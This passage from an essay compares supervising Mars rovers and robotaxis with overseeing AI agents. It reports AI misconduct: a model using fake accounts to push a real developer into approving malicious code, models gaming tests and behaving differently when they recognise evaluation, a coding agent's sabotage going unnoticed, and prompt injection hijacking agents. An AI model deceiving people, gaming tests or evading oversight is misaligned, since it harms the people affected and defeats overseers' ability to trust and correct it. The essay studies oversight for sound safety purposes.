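Machines also have to wait when the person is helping another machine or has not noticed that they need help. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time, so an average wait of 5 minutes would cut the fan-out in the example from five to three. In their simulation, where each operator supervised four aircraft, including the waits lowered predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent. Most of the waiting occurred because operators had not noticed a problem.

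A good display can shorten that wait. Long and colleagues built one that shows which agents need attention. With it, 16 developers completed short coding tasks at a 63 per cent higher rate and, at their busiest, supervised one more agent on average. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. The display helped them see where to look, but they still had to work out whether the code was right.

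The formula suits robots better than AI agents, because a robot in trouble often stops. Olsen and Wood tested a version of it in *Fan-out* with people who steered simulated robots through mazes. On average, people kept 1.5 robots moving if the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 if the robots could plan a way round nearby obstacles. With fewer obstacles in the maze, the average for the robots that could plan rose to 9.1. These robots never crashed, and any moving robot was getting closer to its goal. An AI agent can look just as busy after it has misread its instructions, so its neglect time may end long before anyone notices.

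Dozens of people plan for each rover, although by this reasoning one person might be able to run several, because a rover can work for a whole sol without new commands. The formula is based on human attention being the scarce resource, but on Mars the rover's time is scarcer. A lost sol cost Spirit's team about $4 million. A failed agent run may cost a few dollars, and the user can often start it again, so few runs would justify a meeting of 66 people.

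Rover planners also have more time to review data than people overseeing AI agents. They get a batch of data and have a night to study it. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), while an adult reads about 5. To keep up with three agents writing at once, a person would have to read about 20 times faster than usual.

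Still, Olsen and Goodrich point out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that a delayed signal is much like an inattentive operator. A machine that gets no instructions for 20 minutes has to operate without help, whether the signal is still travelling to Mars or the user is away. Rover practices that prepare the machine for this, such as waypoints and limits that halt a drive, should therefore suit an agent whose supervisor also oversees several others. Practices that require many people to study each result will usually cost too much.

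Preparation also takes up attention. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that could work alone for longer if its operator described the task in formal logic, but writing the description might take so long that the operator would gain nothing. A long planning meeting for a quick agent task has the same drawback.

### Seventy people and 3,000 robotaxis

Robotaxis fall between rovers and AI agents because they are expensive physical machines, but one person helps many of them. The world's commercial fleet more than doubled in 2025 to about 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in Salvador's *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (2026).

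Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026 for its 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Chinese regulators long required about one for every three cars, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, but have since loosened the rule.

Waymo's remote assistants advise a car when its software has low confidence in how to proceed, and the software determines whether to follow the advice. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some staff can also prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles an hour, though Waymo had used this ability only in training.

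At that time, Waymo's cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, so even if constantly busy, they could spend an average of less than two minutes on each ride. The cars evidently do most of the driving themselves. But the average doesn't show how often the cars need help, because brief help on every ride could take the same total time as longer help on every fiftieth. In March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies it had asked refused to say how often their staff intervene.

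The companies assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would not act on dangerous advice. In a letter his office published, the self-driving truck company Aurora wrote that its truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Yet federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

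Markey is a critic of the industry, and one incident cannot establish a rate, but it does show that a human helper can introduce an error that the machine fails to catch. If someone on Opportunity's 2013 shift had given bad advice, colleagues in the room would have had several hours to notice it.

A robotaxi that loses contact with its assistants is often designed to pull over, much as a spacecraft enters safe mode. A stationary rover on Mars is in nobody's way, but a stopped car may block a lane. Stopping can also cause problems in many agent tasks. If an agent halts halfway through paying a company's staff, some employees remain unpaid.

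Waymo's ratio is possible only because its cars can handle most situations alone and usually have somewhere safe to stop. A company that wants one person to supervise 43 agents would need agents that can also handle most situations alone and usually stop safely. Driving is also a much narrower job than the range of tasks people give agents, so Waymo's success does not guarantee that one person could supervise as many agents.

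### Written code and learned behaviour

When Spirit kept restarting, the people who had written its software helped trace the fault to particular settings. An AI model's behaviour comes from training, in which developers adjust billions of numbers in the model until its output scores well. No line of code specifies what the model will do when a login fails. Developers can explain what they trained it to do, but they often can't explain why it did something else.

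Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that supervisors can search this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but that the method is imperfect and may be fragile. The replay of an AutoNav drive shows the paths that the software compared, whereas a chain of thought is text that the model generates, and it can omit the factors that determined what the model did.

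These texts may be becoming less informative. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what they write when told to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some changes came faster than they had anticipated, in the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Tests in which models follow an instruction to leave something out do not show how often they would leave things out in ordinary use.

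Monitoring still catches a good deal. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) concludes from interviews with 25 experts that existing methods largely work on today's systems. However, UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that researchers poorly understand the limits of many of these methods.

The experts disagreed about whether people could prevent harm by monitoring only a model's actions, not its reasoning. In 2004 Spirit's engineers worked out the rover's condition solely from its responses to commands. People can do the same with an agent, but the method works less well if the agent behaves differently when somebody is testing it.

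### Rehearsals that a model may recognise

JPL's sandbox was an imperfect imitation of Mars, but a rover's software does not look for signs that it is in a sandbox. AI models often notice signs that they are being tested. In tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, UK AISI found that in 96 per cent of runs the model considered whether it might be under evaluation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models are catching up in this respect.

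A model can mention a test and then act as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for leaving this point unclear. In 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a choice, but Anthropic said little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

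In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the model took the shortcut in only 7 per cent. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The work is very tentative, according to peralice, who chose a sentence that seemed especially likely to have an effect.

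*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Correctly describing what the test measured improved the model's results, and a wrong description made them worse. For example, a model that thought a locked folder was a test of persistence might look for a way in, while one that thought it was a test of caution might stop. OpenAI, which published the study, has an interest in finding that models behave better with customers than in tests.

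The two results may be compatible. The sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also described what the benchmark measured, so the model may have responded to the description more than to the word "benchmark". If so, a rehearsal could make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is.

Anthropic and UK AISI both investigated the test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

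A rehearsal is still useful for finding misunderstandings. The shop's mover misread the blanks in the old database because of how the data looked, and probably would have whether or not it saw signs of a test. A rehearsal is weaker evidence that an agent will respect a restriction when the work is real. The shop's limits on the agent's access address part of this problem, and comparing the real run with the rehearsal would address another part.

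### Can people learn to see like an agent?

Acting out the rover arm's movements worked because the arm had the same few joints every sol, and an engineer could correct anyone who got the gesture wrong.

Something similar might help with an agent. The shop's second operator could read only the mover's instructions, ignoring what colleagues said in meetings, and ask what "remove the duplicates" would mean to someone who knew nothing else. The operator could also list the tools and keys the mover has. This would show what information is missing without anyone having to guess at the mover's motives.

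Agents, though, write fluently and often in the first person, which tempts people to imagine a human colleague. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the UK AISI test in a simulation and found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. But it also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Someone who read only its reasoning might therefore wrongly conclude that the model had made an honest mistake and that a clear statement about who was real would prevent another. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

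The people in these replications really were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct even though its justifications were not. The mismatch between its answers and its actions is harder to dismiss. A supervisor who relied on either its reasoning or its answers would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

Users also have less time to get to know a model than Opportunity's team had with one rover over 14 years. Companies release new models every few months, and the two versions of Fable responded quite differently to the same sentence. A developer who knew the old version well could misjudge the new one. Rover software changes too, but Perseverance's engineers could list the 14 changes in their 2025 driving update.

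Nobody seems to have tested whether imagining themselves in an agent's position helps people supervise it. An experiment could have one group list the information and actions available to an agent and another group read its reasoning, then ask both to predict its next action. If the first group predicted better, the rover team's exercise would be useful to supervisors of agents too.

### Other people's systems

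A bad drive on Mars can damage the rover and set back the mission, and most of that risk falls on the team members who said they were happy with the plan. An AI agent can harm people who never agreed to take part, such as the police officers who have to sort real tips from false ones, even if everyone at the company running it is happy with the plan. XenoSpectrum reports that in the UK AISI test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. A poll of the people running the test could not have included that developer.

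A team could ask one member to speak for outsiders, as an engineer speaks for the rover's safety. But an engineer can simulate a drive, and usually knows more about the rover's limits than the scientists do. That team member may know very little about the systems and people affected by an agent's actions.

Some of the people an AI agent encounters may be hostile and adapt to its behavior, whereas the hazards on Mars do not adapt to a rover. Attackers can hide instructions in a webpage or an email so that an agent follows those instead of its user's, a method called prompt injection.

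Once an agent is working for an attacker, its supervisor has to look for deception as well as mistakes. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent missed sabotage by a coding agent. Even with explicit warnings, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code. Rover teams check each other's commands assuming that everyone wants the drive to succeed. Banks and computer security teams have more experience with people who try to get past checks, and may be better models for this part of oversight.

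Commercial pressure also affects the supervision of AI agents. In September 2026, OpenAI said it did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival, a risk the Spirit rover's team did not face.

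Rover teams worked under pressure too, and the rush to build Spirit contributed to its memory fault. But NASA published a detailed account of that fault, which other engineers could use. The robotaxi companies have not disclosed how often their staff intervene, which shows how competition can keep the most useful figures private. AI companies have been more open about some of their failures.

Finally, the users of an agent rarely share a mission. Rover scientists expected to work together again the next day, and often for years, which gave them a reason to compromise. Thousands of people may use the same agent for unrelated jobs, so seeking consensus among them would make no sense. Instead, the company that makes the agent sets its defaults, an employer may add rules, and each user gives it a task. A team such as the shop's does share a purpose, but perhaps for only three days, which is little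 time to build trust.

### Agent tasks with a rover's stakes

Some agent tasks still resemble rover work. Suppose an agent plans an experiment that will use up a laboratory's only sample and take a week to give a result. The scientists cannot correct the experiment halfway or repeat it. An hour of discussion among six people would be a small loss compared with wasting the sample, and one of them might know why the obvious method will fail.

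UK AISI has slowed down for similar reasons. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents acted against real people. Before resuming them, it tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring the tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. By 1 October, about two months after it reported the incident, it was able to resume most of its testing. The agents could have started again within minutes, but the institute judged that another incident would be worse than the delay.

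Work on Mars is slow as well as costly and irreversible. The rover has to wait for commands anyway, so its team can use the time to discuss a risky drive. Agents can do irreversible things very quickly, as PocketOS discovered. To get similar time for discussion, an agent's supervisors have to create the delay themselves, for example by withholding a key it needs until they have agreed on the next step.
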